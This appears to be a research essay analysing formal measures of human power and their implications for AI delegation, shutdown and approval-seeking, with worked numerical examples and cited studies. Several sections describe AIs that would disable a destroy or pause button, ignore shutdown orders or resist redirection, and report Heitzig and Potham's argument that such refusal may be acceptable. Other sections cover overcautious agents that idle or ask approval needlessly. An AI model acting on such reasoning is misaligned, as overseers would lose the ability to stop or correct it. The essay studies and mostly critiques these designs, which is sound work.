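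For a promise like the wage order, Heitzig and Potham's measure may still favour the landowner if the AI predicts the lender's reaction and looks far enough ahead. Proposition 9 doesn't establish this, because it involves only one human and therefore no lender to persuade.

An AI that assumes its principal is perfectly rational offers even less to someone who fears temptation, because it expects her never to give in. Ulysses needed a crew who would ignore his later orders, and the landowner might likewise want her AI to promise to refuse if she asks for the holiday money. The AI would expect her to manage either saving or the holiday without help. Refusing her the money would rule out the holiday without making her any more likely to save, so by the AI's measure the promise would only reduce her power. The AI would therefore decline, without considering whether her earlier or later wish should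 prevail.

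## Delegation and the surrender of control

When people delegate a decision, they let someone else choose for them, whereas a promise or a locked savings account removes one option and leaves them to choose among the rest. Suppose the landowner is tired of comparing floor plans after two years, so she tells her AI to choose either a house or a workshop and sign the contract for her.

Being able to delegate doesn't change her empowerment. Besides signing for a house, signing for a workshop or waiting, she can now let the AI choose, but it would order one of the same two buildings. She can reach no new outcome, so she still has 1.58 bits. Her empowerment would rise only if the AI could get her something she can't order herself, such as a design she would never have found. Once she has delegated and can no longer affect the AI's pick, her empowerment falls to 0, however capable the AI is.

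Goal-attainment power falls less, at least at first. With the earlier figures (a discount factor of 0.9 and ζ at 2), she has 1.39 bits this spring if she chooses for herself. If the AI tosses a coin between the two buildings, she has 0.49 bits, and if it is certain to order a house, she has 0.86. The certain house scores higher because the measure increases with reliability. So an AI maximizing her power this spring would choose one building in advance and order it for every landowner who asked, whatever they wanted.

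This happens because the measure varies the person's goal but keeps the AI's policy fixed, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out. The landowner's two years of talk about a house don't raise her power, because they are already part of the present state. If the AI follows that record, a landowner who has just changed her mind will still get a house. But if she adds a few words when she delegates, such as "somewhere quiet to sleep", her power goes back up, because a landowner who wanted a workshop would have said something else.

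### Queen Alice and her servants

Value-sensitivity power is the gain from acting on one's own values rather than random ones. Harms illustrated it with Queen Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. She rates pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50 on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The servants are incompetent at first, bringing what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time.

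Pizza then arrives on 64.5% of evenings, and cake and broccoli on 17.75% each, for an average of 44.5 points on Alice's scale. Someone with random values is equally likely to favour any of the three foods, which gives an average of 13.3 points on the same scale. Alice's power is the difference, about 31.

| What the servants do | How often she gets pizza | Her average score | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
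| Bring her order 70% of the time | 64.5% | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Always bring her order | 90% | 70 | 56.7 |
| Read her mind and ignore her orders | 100% | 80 | 0 |

The last row is surprising because Alice eats best when she has no power. The formula tests whether her orders matter by keeping her order the same while the servants read someone else's values. Obedient servants still bring what she ordered, but mind-reading servants bring the other person's favourite. That is worth 13.3 points to Alice on average, and subtracting the usual 13.3 gives her a power of zero.

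Harms's measure would also give zero to an AI that took over the world and then ran it to everyone's taste, though most measures of satisfaction would rate such a takeover highly. The measure gives the same score to an AI that pressures Alice into ordering pizza every night because pizza is the easiest food to supply. She would then order pizza whatever her values were, so her orders would no longer express them. Harms has since withdrawn the formula, for reasons that don't affect these cases.

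Suppose Alice is tired of ordering the wrong thing one evening in ten, so she tells her servants to stop asking and bring whatever they can see she would like. She sincerely wants this arrangement, and it gains her 10 points per dinner. Yet the formula gives her zero power over every dinner from then on, just as if the servants had seized the menu. Her instruction to use good judgement also scores zero on the evening she gives it, because the food depends on the values the servants read, not on her words. She would have got full credit that evening for an order with definite content, such as to bring pizza every night.

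One way around this is to measure Alice's power over who chooses her dinner, since she has none over what she eats. Suppose she values letting the servants choose at 50 points and choosing for herself at 0. A person with random values is equally likely to want either arrangement and so averages 25 points, which makes Alice's power over the arrangement 50 − 25, or 25 points. An AI that scored only power over dinners would resist her instruction, but one that also scored power over arrangements could have a reason to follow it. Its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each.

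### One dinner, a standing order and a permanent grant

How much Alice gives up depends mostly on whether she can reverse the decision. Suppose her servants can't read minds but remember her past orders, so they bring pizza unless she tells them otherwise. For simplicity, suppose also that she no longer orders the wrong food by mistake. Let r be the probability that she can change the dinner if she wants something else.

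With the default in place, Alice gets her 80 points. A person with random values who could always overrule the servants would get their own favourite, worth 13.3 on Alice's scale. A person who could never overrule them would get pizza, worth 80. The subtracted term is therefore 13.3r + 80(1 − r), and her power is:

Power = 80 − [13.3r + 80(1 − r)] ≈ 66.7 × r

| What Alice grants | Power over tonight's dinner | Power over each later dinner |
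|---|---|---|
| Tonight's dinner only | 0 | 66.7 |
| All dinners until she objects, and she always would | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| All dinners until she objects, but she would manage it one time in ten | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| All dinners permanently | 0 | 0 |

If Alice delegates a single dinner, her decision to delegate shapes the outcome, because the servants choose only if she asks them to. She loses control only until the meal ends. Even an AI that did not count her decision to delegate as an exercise of control would have little reason to resist it, provided that it also counted her control over later dinners. A single task can still have permanent results, as with the landowner's building.

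Alice loses nothing by granting a standing authority that she can cancel, as long as r is 1. Each evening she could speak up and change the menu, so staying silent is also a choice that shapes dinner. Nobody has to ask whether a grant she made years ago still expresses her values. She also loses no empowerment, since she can still bring about any of the three dinners.

However, r can fall without anyone changing the terms. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, actual control over what happens. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A system that lists the options and describes the trade-offs can therefore acquire real authority even if managers still sign off every decision. Similarly, Alice's right to order soup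 is of very little use to her if her servants never mention that the kitchen can make it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) defends people's right to let AI agents operate their online accounts, provided that the user authorizes the agent and can revoke its authority, that this authority is limited in scope, and that others can audit what the agent does. The auditing condition is the easiest to overlook. If a landowner can dismiss her AI at any time but can't find out what it has signed, her r is low in practice, even though her power to dismiss it makes r look high.

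After a permanent transfer, r is 0, and only the original grant can count in the transfer's favour. On the day Alice makes the grant, it is her action and it changes the outcome. The AI's choice therefore depends on how much that day weighs against all the dinners that follow. Harms considered giving every moment equal weight. The AI would then have a strong reason to decline, because Alice would have no power over dinner at any later moment. But if the AI had already accepted, the first command would go on counting forever, and no later change of mind could erase it. Harms was unsure whether this is good or bad, since it would also protect a good instruction if a brain tumour later damaged the principal's judgement.

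Harms preferred to put most of the weight on the present. An AI that did so would accept the authority today and give it back tomorrow if Alice asked, so she could not make the grant permanent by entrusting it to the AI. She could still lose control if the AI carried out her wish by some other means, such as destroying the only key to the kitchen, and its focus on the present would give it little reason to hesitate.

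Heitzig and Potham suggest a safeguard against people becoming too dependent on an AI. Its designers could make it assume that at any time it has a small chance of breaking down and acting at random, or even of starting to work against human power. If it assumed a 1% chance each year, it would estimate about a 40% chance of failing within 50 years. After such a failure, Alice could cancel an ordinary standing authority, provided the AI still let her, but not a permanent one. The safeguard would therefore also give the AI a reason to prefer the ordinary kind, even if it knew nothing about her tastes.

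### What people pay to keep a decision

People often keep control of a decision even when they would earn more by delegating it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separates the value people place on control itself from its practical benefits. Participants first stated the minimum terms on which they would let an agent decide. At those terms, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been worth the same to them. The researchers then turned the two options into lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities but no decision to make, and asked participants to value each one. Most valued the delegation lottery more highly, which means they had been giving up money to stay in control.

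In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler had people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Some people bet on themselves because they overrate their own ability, so the researchers separately asked participants how likely they thought they and their partners were to be right. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings for control.

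People show the same reluctance with AI. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two paid experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could delegate to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, so distrust of machines may not be the main cause of the reluctance.

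In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured how reluctance to delegate to an AI affects people's gains in a negotiation. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player had a private value for each colour. In one game an AI advisor recommended moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own proposals, and in a third an AI delegate could act for the player. Players could ignore the AI on any turn. The advisor was the favourite of 44% of players and the delegate of only 19%, but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate.

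All three assistants ran on the same model, and the AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own. But players often changed or ignored suggestions from the advisor and the coach. An AI that protects its principal's control would favour the advisor, as would one that learned from what people say they like, and in this game both would leave people poorer. The researchers could tell a good trade from a bad one because chips have a known value, but nobody has a similar way to check whether the landowner should have a house. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving users a period in which to veto a delegate's proposals, so that they could object without having to approve every move.

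Many people seem to want to delegate tasks to an AI without giving up control. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might take over. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel than physical or mental health tasks, and they wanted less automation where they feared losing the fulfilment of doing the task themselves. In their own words, they often said that the AI could do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. These are opinions about imagined situations, and people may supervise an agent much less once it has worked well for a month.

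These findings suggest that an AI shouldn't take over a decision merely because it would decide better, since people value control itself and none of the measures of options includes that value. But people who usually keep decisions for themselves probably mean it when they ask an AI to decide. An AI that treats every such request with suspicion adds to a reluctance to delegate that already costs people money.

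### Authority that nobody can take back

Philosophers have long argued about the extreme case, in which a person sells herself into slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that the law is right not to enforce such a contract. He reasoned that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but someone who becomes a slave gives up all later use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of leaving the choice to her.

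By Mill's argument, an AI should refuse permanent authority over a person's life, however sincerely she offers it. The argument resembles an option-preserving objective, but Mill did not extend it to every loss of freedom, which would have ruled out even selling a house. He accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom in some way. A person who sells her house can still decide everything else, including what her AI does tomorrow. If she gives an AI permanent general authority, she can't correct any of its later mistakes.

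In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg compared personal autonomy to the sovereignty of a state, which includes the right to give sovereignty up. He rejected the idea that a person's liberty is a quantity for others to protect against her own choices, as long as those choices are truly hers. *Legal Paternalism* (1971) allowed the state to step in when a dangerous choice is not fully voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Few people would freely choose slavery, and the evidence in any one case is likely to be poor, so he thought the state might be justified in presuming that no such choice is voluntary, as the least risky policy.

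Feinberg's test is harder for an AI to apply than for a court, because the AI would be judging a grant made to itself. It may have advised the person for years, and its advice may have led her to make the offer. To apply the test carefully, the AI would need somebody else to check that she understood the grant and had not merely come to depend on the AI. If nobody could check, the AI would have to refuse under Feinberg's presumption, as it would under Mill's argument, but because she may not have chosen freely.

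Robert Nozick took the opposite side in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. On this view, an AI may accept permanent authority from someone who knowingly offers it. But Nozick also wrote that a free system would let people bind themselves never to make such a sale, so a principal could tell her AI today to refuse any permanent grant she offers in future. He added that people may make some choices for themselves that nobody else may make for them. If the principal is a company or a government, its leaders therefore could not use his argument to give an AI permanent power over people who never agreed.

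The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because the AI can usually offer a substitute. If Alice wants her servants to choose every dinner for the rest of her life, she can give them authority for a year and renew it each January. She gets the same dinners and can still correct a mistake. A reader of Nozick may reply that she asked for a permanent arrangement and the AI should not replace it. The substitute does limit her sovereignty, but that harm is small compared with the harm of wrongly accepting a grant that she can never withdraw.

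A renewable grant is a poor substitute only when the principal needs to be unable to withdraw it, as with the landowner's wage order or Ulysses's ropes. A grant the principal can't withdraw should have a narrow purpose and an end. The lender needs the wage order until the landowner repays the debt, and Ulysses's crew need to ignore him only until the ship is out of earshot of the sirens.

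## Orders to shut down or destroy the AI

Giving an AI revocable authority is safe only if the AI lets people revoke it. Suppose the landowner's AI now manages her money, letters and contracts, and she orders it to shut down for good. She will lose whatever it could have done for her, so an objective that protects her options can count the order as a loss, as it did with her building contract. The stakes are higher than they were with the house, because she could still switch off an AI that blocked the house, but she may have no remedy left if it blocks its own shutdown.

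### A single order

Harms tested value-sensitivity power on a small model of shutdown from Soares and colleagues. The AI acts first and could disable the off-switch or the person who might use it. Then the principal acts, and the AI responds.

Suppose the AI already knows that the landowner wants it off. By Harms's analysis, it still won't shut down at the first stage, because it could then no longer respond if she ordered something else. For example, say she scores 100 points if the AI is off and 0 if it is on, and random values are equally likely to favor either. If the AI waits and obeys, she gets 100 points by acting on her own values and would average 50 by acting on random ones, so her power is the difference, 50 points. If it shuts down in advance, she gets 100 points whatever she orders, so her power is zero, as it was for Queen Alice with her mind-reading servants.

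The AI therefore uses the first stage to make sure the landowner can say what she wants. It shuts down when she tells it to, because doing so makes her order effective.

An AI that shuts down because it has inferred its principal's wishes might also ignore an order to shut down because it has inferred that she doesn't mean it. Harms made the same point about machines that act on people's innermost desires, arguing that one that was confident it knew better would not stop when told to. Waiting for an order is meant to guard against this, but it means the AI keeps running even when it knows that nobody wants it to, which may seem perverse. The AI also keeps running if its principal wants it off but has no way to tell it.

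### Ten days of orders

Harms noted that this model leaves out the AI's useful work. A real principal gives the AI a task first and tells it to stop later, so the designers have to combine the values of her power at different times. Harms first tried an average that weights every moment equally.

Suppose the landowner gives one order a day for ten days, and has 50 points of power on each day that the AI does as she says. On the first day she orders it to shut down permanently. If it obeys, she has 50 points that day and none on the other nine, for an average of 5. If it ignores this order and obeys her on the other nine days, the average is 45. It would ignore further shutdown orders through the eighth day for the same reason.

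Harms cautiously concluded that it is "less clear" that the AI should shut down early when many steps remain. Harms also thought that such an AI might refuse to spend resources, in case the principal wanted them later. Telling it that she won't want them doesn't help, because the formula gives her later selves random values regardless of any evidence about what she will actually want. Even if she explained on the first day that she was emigrating and would never need an AI again, it would keep itself running for a later self who might want anything.

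The average also distorts the factor meant to protect her values, which compares them with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. If it had done nothing, she would probably have switched it off and bought another, and the replacement might have changed her values over the years. The original AI would then have a reason to change them in the same way.

### Giving most of the weight to today

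To repair this, Harms proposed giving the present much more weight than the past or future. An AI has to infer the date from clocks and records, so each moment would be weighted by the probability that it is the present. An AI that is 97% sure that today is the first day would give that day a weight of 0.97 and split the remaining 0.03 among the other days. Obeying the shutdown order then scores 0.97 × 50, or 48.5 points, and ignoring it scores 1.5. In this example, the AI obeys whenever today has more than half of the total weight.

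An AI with these weights has almost no reason to treat an order to destroy itself differently from an order to pause. The two orders differ only in what happens later, so the AI would destroy itself as promptly after a slip of the tongue as after a considered decision. Harms wondered whether leaving some weight on nearby moments would make the AI check with the principal first, but called this wishful thinking.

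A reader raised another problem, that an AI that cares only about today might alter itself so that it still serves today's principal tomorrow. Harms replied that it would do so only if the principal's order showed that she wanted this, but conceded that an order can seem to show it by accident. If almost everyone who would ever say "make paperclips" cared about nothing except paperclips, the AI could take those words as a request to make itself impossible to redirect. The reader also asked whether an AI in the middle of a task would leave the principal free to tell it to stop, but Harms did not settle this in that exchange.

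Harms has since withdrawn the formula, but any formula that adds up a person's power over time still needs a weight for future power. An AI that gives future power a lot of weight will be reluctant to let that person shut it down.

### A pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham reach a similar result with goal-attainment power. In their Proposition 10, an AI decides whether to enable a pause button and whether to enable a destroy button. The person can restart a paused AI by pressing the pause button again, but destruction is final. For most parameter values, the AI enables the pause button and disables the destroy button.

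The person has y bits of power over her ordinary affairs while the AI is helping her and a smaller amount, x bits, when it isn't. Each working button adds 1 bit, because she can choose whether to use it. After she destroys the AI, she has x bits forever. The AI assumes that each year she will have it paused with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

As before, a year at I bits costs 2^(−I). With the AI's discount factor written as γ, the expected costs are:

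Neither button: 2^(−y) / (1 − γ)

Pause only: [(1 − γp) × 2^(−y−1) + γp × 2^(−x−1)] / (1 − γ)

Both buttons: [(1 − γp) × 2^(−y−2) + γp × 2^(−x−2) + γq × 2^(−x) / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ + γq)

The last term in the brackets for both buttons is the cost of doing without the AI forever. Suppose the landowner has 3 bits with the AI's help and 1 bit without it, and γ is 0.9:

| What the AI enables | Pause 10%, destroy 0.5% | Pause 10%, destroy 5% | Pause 50%, destroy 5% |
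|---|---|---|---|
| Neither button | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Pause only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.47 |
| Both buttons | 0.60 | 1.83 | 2.06 |

Lower costs are better. In the first column the AI enables both buttons, because it places value on a choice that she will hardly ever make. In the second it disables the destroy button, and in the third it disables both. The AI leaves the destroy button working only if it is nearly sure that she won't press it. If she pauses the AI in 10% of years, q must be below about 1%, or below about 0.1% if γ is 0.99.

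The pause button depends on how useful the AI believes it is. It enables this button, rather than neither, when:

γp × (2^(y−x) − 1) < 1

If the AI thinks its help is worth 2 bits, it accepts being paused in up to 37% of years. At 5 bits the limit is under 4%, and at 10 bits it is about 0.1%. In the earlier version of their work, Heitzig and Potham say that an AI that considers itself very empowering might disable even the pause button.

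The proof of Proposition 10 understates this effect. It uses y raised to a negative power as the yearly cost, but the paper's definitions give 2^(−y). In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, where y is 100, x is 90 and γ is 0.99, they find that the AI enables the pause button if p is below about 1 in 11. With the corrected cost, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The general pattern still holds, but an AI that provides this much help would tolerate hardly any pausing.

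### Whether the refusal is a fault

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI would sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They argue that it would refuse only when this increases total human power, so the refusal isn't clearly undesirable. Their argument is somewhat persuasive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also allows that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances. If an AI is running a patient's ventilator and a visitor leans on the shutdown button, people would want the AI to keep going.

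But the landowner may want the AI gone because its estimate of her power is wrong. Suppose it manages her affairs so badly that she has 0 bits of power with it and would have 1 bit without it. With these figures and the table's 10% and 5% chances, enabling neither button would cost 10, enabling only the pause button 4.8, and enabling both 3.2. An AI with the correct estimate would therefore let her destroy it, but one that wrongly estimates her power at 3 bits uses the second column of the table and disables the destroy button.

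Proposition 10 can't represent this disagreement, because it assumes that the AI's help increases her power. It also treats p and q as fixed, so the AI learns nothing about its own performance when she reaches for the button. The 2026 version of the reply says total power rises "as measured by" the formula. That qualification, which the 2025 version lacks, allows for this error. The randomness that Heitzig and Potham build into their AI's choices would sometimes leave the destroy button working, but only by chance.

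A better response is for the AI to treat her decision as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that knows its estimate of what people want may be wrong. If a person who understands her own interests tries to switch it off, this suggests it was about to do harm, so it has a reason not to disable the switch.

The same idea applies to the landowner's case. Suppose the AI assigns a 90% chance to leaving her with 3 bits and a 10% chance to leaving her with 0, and she would have 1 bit without the AI. If we ignore the bits that the button itself adds, the expected cost without a destroy button is 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 10, or about 2.1. If she can tell a good AI from a bad one and destroys only a bad one, after its first year, the expected cost with the button is about 1.7. The AI therefore enables the button.

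This depends on her judgement and on the AI's doubts about itself. If she would also destroy a good AI by mistake in more than about 1.7% of years, the AI disables the button again. If the AI is certain that it isn't harmful, it considers only the risk that she destroys it by mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the off-switch result weakens in the same two cases, when the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident.

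Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), objects to making shutdown depend on so much going right. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns what a person wants while working with her. Carey wants the shutdown button to be a last resort that still works when the AI's initial beliefs or its reward are wrong. A small, verified module would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. The AI would have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. The landowner could then turn the AI off without first convincing it that it was failing her.

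### Counting only power over the AI

A measure of only the landowner's power over the AI, such as the one in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, would ignore how much the AI helps her with everything else. Suppose she can leave the AI running, pause it with one button or destroy it with another. These three options give her log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of power over the AI. Without the destroy button, she has two options, or 1 bit. Disabling that button therefore counts as a loss, however useful the AI believes itself to be.

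This advantage can disappear if the AI adds up the measure over many years. After she destroys the AI, she has no policy left to change, so the measure is 0 bits from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pause button alone gives a total of 10 bits, and both buttons give 1.58 / (0.1 + 0.9q). If q is above about 6.5%, the total for both is lower, so the AI has a reason to disable the destroy button. A commenter on the essay noticed a related incentive to let people make only trivial changes, because a drastic one could prevent the AI from accepting more.

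Turner, who wrote the essay, called the measure unsafe for a smart AI to optimize and did not propose it as a goal. The measure can be high even if the AI kills the principal just before making the change she asked for.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set a requirement for the AI to meet instead of a quantity to maximize. They define "shutdown instructability", a form of corrigibility, and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements for an AI: it should shut down on request, keep people informed enough to request shutdown when that would benefit them, and ensure that shutting down does no harm.

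The condition about harm covers the reasonable part of Heitzig and Potham's worry about people who rely on an AI. If the landowner's AI runs her heating in January, it should hand over the controls before it switches off and tell her if nobody will be able to restore it. But it may not refuse on the grounds that, by its calculation, she would have more power if it stayed on.

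## When the AI keeps asking or does nothing

An AI that obeys every order to shut down can still be useless while it is running. If its designers count lost options as harm, it may score best by doing nothing, or it may ask its principal to approve every step.

### Breaking eggs

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot forbidden ever to make its starting state unreachable will never make an omelette, however large the reward, because breaking eggs can't be undone. They compare this with a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in its path. A robot should go around the vase, even though that takes slightly longer, but it should still break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes rules out both kinds of breakage.

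Their weighted penalty avoids this, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for breaking a vase or a few eggs. Walking through the vase would save a second, worth only 1 point, so the robot goes around it. The omelette is worth 20 points, so the robot cracks the eggs. Any penalty between 1 and 20 points would have worked.

### Ranking caution above the task

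If a large reward can outweigh a lost egg, it might also outweigh obedience. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that when training merges every norm into a single score, nothing guarantees that obedience will win in a conflict with the task. Nayebi's design therefore scores five things separately, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the assistant gets +1 if it proposes an action and waits for a yes or no. It gets −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
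2. Switch access: it loses points if it changes the chance that its off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it gets +1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses points if it disturbs any of a list of other conditions, such as a working power supply.
5. The task: it gets between −B and B points for how well the task turns out.

Nayebi adds these scores together, but chooses the weights so that the assistant never gives up a higher item to gain on a lower one. For the last two items, this requires:

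Weight on low impact × smallest possible impact > weight on the task × 2B

The best and worst possible results of the task differ by 2B. If B is 1 and the smallest possible impact is 0.1, low impact needs more than 20 times the weight of the task, say 21 times. Suppose the list of conditions includes intact eggs, and cracking a few counts as an impact of 0.1. The robot loses 2.1 points for cracking them, while the best possible omelette beats the worst alternative by only 2. If the robot has any option with no impact, it will leave the eggs alone, just as it would under a ban.

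In Nayebi's one-round version, the robot can only act, ask or switch itself off, so doing nothing isn't an option. It asks because the other two choices score −1 on deference. The person then decides whether the robot goes ahead.

But the robot still chooses what to tell her, and the eggs get broken only if she approves. Since low impact ranks above the task, the robot has a reason to pick true statements that will make her refuse, such as a long list of things that can go wrong with an omelette. Nayebi's proof assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message with no impact, and that it picks whichever of these best serves the task. For the omelette, the only messages with no impact are the ones that make her refuse.

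In the version with many rounds, designers can include doing nothing among the actions. The robot could then ask permission to do nothing. This would earn the full score for deference and have no impact, so in any single round it would score higher than every task that disturbs something on the list.

Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds has a similar effect. Each action adds to a running total of lost human control, by an amount the designers set according to the action's risk. A corrigible assistant may not add more to the total, on average, than it would by doing nothing. Taken literally, this rule means that if doing nothing adds zero, the assistant may take only actions the designers have rated as completely risk-free.

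Designers can avoid much of this idleness by keeping the list of protected conditions short. If the list covers only the off switch and the power supply, cracking eggs doesn't count as impact. Doing nothing then has no advantage on the first four items, so the AI chooses based on the reward for the task. The landowner's AI would propose her building contract if the empty plot were not on the list. But then the low-impact item wouldn't protect her from a contract she didn't want, and she would have to catch the mistake when the AI asked for approval.

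Nayebi also proves that the person's average benefit from the task is at least zero. The proof assumes that shutting the assistant down is harmless on average, and that she refuses every action she can expect to be worse than a shutdown. This guarantee is useful protection against harm, but an assistant that never did anything could also meet it.

In an online discussion of Harms's work, one commenter argued that developers can't train an AI only for corrigibility because it would do nothing. Developers would also have to train it to act, the commenter said, and the two kinds of training would conflict. Another commenter replied that a corrigible AI, as Harms uses the term, would carry out its principal's requests as part of being corrigible. The first commenter then read some of Harms's essays and conceded that they described a quite different idea.

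The reply is right about Harms's proposal, in which obeying an order is one way of giving the principal power, but not about every definition. Nayebi's deference score rewards waiting for approval and doesn't account for earlier instructions, so a robot just told to make an omelette would still have to ask whether to make it.

### How many times to ask

One more question can be worthwhile if people sometimes give the wrong order. Heitzig and Potham work out the best number of questions in their Proposition 8. A person wants either A or B, for example a house or a workshop. She gives an order, and the AI asks her to confirm it k − 1 times, so k is the number of answers she gives in all, including the order itself. Each answer takes one time step and has a probability ε of being a mistake. If she confirms every time, the AI obeys and the matter is closed. Otherwise she starts again with a new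 order. Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is:

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ × (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

She answers correctly every time with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. With probability εᵏ she makes a mistake every time, so she gives the wrong order, confirms it at every check and ends up with the wrong building. With the remaining probability, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ, her answers conflict and she has to start again. Her discount factor is γ, and γᵏ is the discount for the k steps that each attempt takes. Dividing by the denominator accounts for the possibility that she needs more than one attempt.

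In Heitzig and Potham's example, γ is 0.99 and she makes mistakes 10% of the time:

| Confirmations after the order | Chance of the right building in the end | Average number of steps | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 99.98% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The best value of k is 2, which means the principal gives an order and the AI asks her to confirm it once. That question catches most of her mistakes, and further questions catch too few to justify the delay.

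More questions also stop more correct orders, because each one gives her another chance to make a mistake. If she has ordered the right building, she wrongly stops the order 10% of the time with one confirmation and 27% of the time with three. In the model she can always try again, but if the builder's offer lasted for only one attempt, her chance of getting the right building would fall from 90% without a confirmation to 81% with one. Her chance of getting the wrong building would also fall, from 10% to 1%, but that would not improve C, because C treats the wrong building and no building as equally bad. In this case, the AI would therefore not ask.

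The best number of questions rises with the principal's error rate and then falls. With γ at 0.99, the AI asks no questions if she errs 1% of the time, one at 10% and two at 30%. At 49% it asks none again, because her answers are hardly better than coin tosses. It also asks more questions if she is more patient (a higher γ). At a 10% error rate, it asks two if γ is 0.999 and none if γ is 0.9. An AI that maximized empowerment would have no reason to ask at any error rate, because empowerment doesn't account for human mistakes.

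These figures assume an AI that cares only about her present power. A more far-sighted AI would also gain from the delay itself, so it might ask more questions than her mistakes justify. The model also assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she orders the wrong building because someone mislabelled the plans, she will probably confirm it every time the AI asks.

### What people do when an AI asks

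Many software developers now answer such questions all day because they work with AI agents that write and run code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how the company's coding agent originally asked for approval, by default, before every command and every file change, so users couldn't give it a large task and walk away. If nobody is there to answer, asking can amount to doing nothing. Anthropic states that when a program runs the agent without a chosen permission mode, the software denies any step that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance.

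When people are there to answer an agent's requests, they nearly always approve them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of the agent's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

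Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. The blog Hyrax describes a test that provides better evidence. Human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The share that the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

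Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual steps by reflex. People may reject plans more often than individual steps because a plan contains more to disagree with. Even so, asking the landowner one question about her whole project would probably protect her better than asking fifty about its details.

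Habitual approval changes the result of Proposition 8. Suppose the landowner still gives the wrong order 10% of the time but says yes to 97% of requests for confirmation, whatever she ordered. Asking once then gives a C of about 0.88, compared with 0.89 for not asking, so an AI with an accurate model of her would stop asking.

The problem is more serious for Nayebi's design, because its proof of benefit depends on a person who refuses harmful proposals. In Nayebi's example of what happens without such a person, the assistant asks before acting and tells the truth, but it still does harm because the overseer always says yes.

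In 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default on several of its plans. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway.

Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, also uses a classifier to review some of its agent's actions. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks one, it first sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a narrower or safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. So an AI that can't take one step can look for another before it asks the user or gives up.

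### Choosing where to stop

An agent could ask less often by asking only about steps that nobody can undo. According to the software company Cosmic, an Anthropic study found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so such an agent would ask about once in every 125 actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives sending a message to an outside recipient as an example of an irreversible action. The agent would have to recognise an irreversible step before taking it, which is harder for a message than for a deleted file because the harm depends on who reads the message.

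Anthropic's automatic review also considers how clearly the user asked. In Anthropic's example, a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tries to delete some permanently. The reviewer blocks the deletion because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone. This is more useful than a ban on irreversible steps, because the user can still get the branches deleted by specifying which ones.

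Ellis and colleagues instead used predictability to decide where their coding assistant should stop. It suggests the obvious part of a program, then stops without asking any questions and leaves the real choices to the programmer.

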